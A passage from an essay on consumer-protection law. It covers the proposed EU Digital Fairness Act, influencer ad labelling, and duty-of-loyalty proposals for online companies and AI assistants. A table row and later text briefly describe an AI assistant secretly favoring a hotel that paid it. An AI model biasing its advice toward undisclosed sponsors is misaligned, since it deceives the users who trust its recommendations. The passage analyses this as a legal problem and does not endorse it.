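The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. As of December it was not law, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every business with an online interface, and allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

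Influencers would have to label each paid message with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The experiments on native ads support using "advertisement", but "commercial collaboration" may be vague enough to confuse people.

The draft would also start counting continued use of a service as a consumer decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A feed that deceives people into scrolling could then break the law even if they buy nothing. Under the draft, personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, as can age or disability. Sibony and colleagues consider it an open question whether the draft would protect people who shop through AI agents.

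The Commission's impact assessment had favored a ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal prohibits only profiling of minors and the use of sensitive data. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that several other restrictions would also protect only minors.

### Disclosed influence on what people want

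Most of these rules target deception, hidden payment or the use of certain data. Here is roughly how they would treat four practices, leaving aside national gambling laws:

| Practice | United States | EU law in force | Proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A streamer hides a casino's payment | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| An assistant secretly favors a hotel that paid | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
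| A platform uses health data to target a labeled ad | Depends on the data and the state | Illegal | Illegal |
| An app promotes labeled gambling streams until an adult comes to prefer them | Probably legal | Probably legal | Unclear |

In the last case, the viewer knows who paid for the promotion and isn't deceived. The FTC could still call the promotion unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. But the FTC would need evidence of the injury, and researchers have hardly begun to measure such harms. The AI Act also requires significant harm. The proposed European act would regulate addictive design, which might cover some of these apps, but an app can change a viewer's tastes without addictive features.

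The lack of a law against changing what people want is partly deliberate. Such a law would also forbid a record label from promoting classical music, and lawmakers have good reason not to decide which tastes adults may acquire.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would instead regulate the relationship between the company and its user. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compares large online companies to doctors and lawyers, who know a great deal about people who have to trust them. The law treats these professionals as fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interests. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a similar rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under their rule, a company that people trust with their data could not use that data or design its products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

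A legal duty to act in users' interests would apply even when influence is disclosed. A doctor who tells a patient about payments from a drug company still can't prescribe the wrong drug. The duty suits AI assistants particularly well because people give them personal details, ask them for advice, and seldom see the alternatives. It would also spare users from having to detect bias, which most do badly.

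Some evidence comes from finance. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, compared sales of deferred annuities, a retirement savings product, in American states with different legal duties for brokers. A fiduciary duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year. But investment returns are much easier to measure than the value users get from what they watch.

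Lina Khan and David Pozen argue against treating companies as information fiduciaries in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users watch more ads. Unlike doctors, these companies make their money by selling the attention of the people they would have a duty to serve. Khan and Pozen worry that a vague duty would make companies look trustworthy without changing their business model, and would distract lawmakers from limiting the companies' power. A strict duty might end advertising-funded services that many people value and couldn't afford to replace.

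Courts would also have to decide what a user's interests are. The tests described earlier give conflicting answers when someone objected to a change beforehand but is happy with it now, and judges are no better equipped than philosophers to resolve the conflict. A company afraid of lawsuits might respond by showing users only familiar material.

Lawmakers could adopt a narrower rule that forbids an assistant from taking payments that influence its advice. A regulator can enforce such a rule without a theory of what is good for people. Britain similarly banned most commissions in 2012 for financial advisers who recommend investments to the public. But a ban on such payments wouldn't cover a feed that changes users' tastes to increase viewing time, since no sponsor pays for a particular recommendation there. For feeds, a court could limit a duty of loyalty to the clearest cases, such as a company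 that keeps promoting gambling to someone who has asked it to stop.
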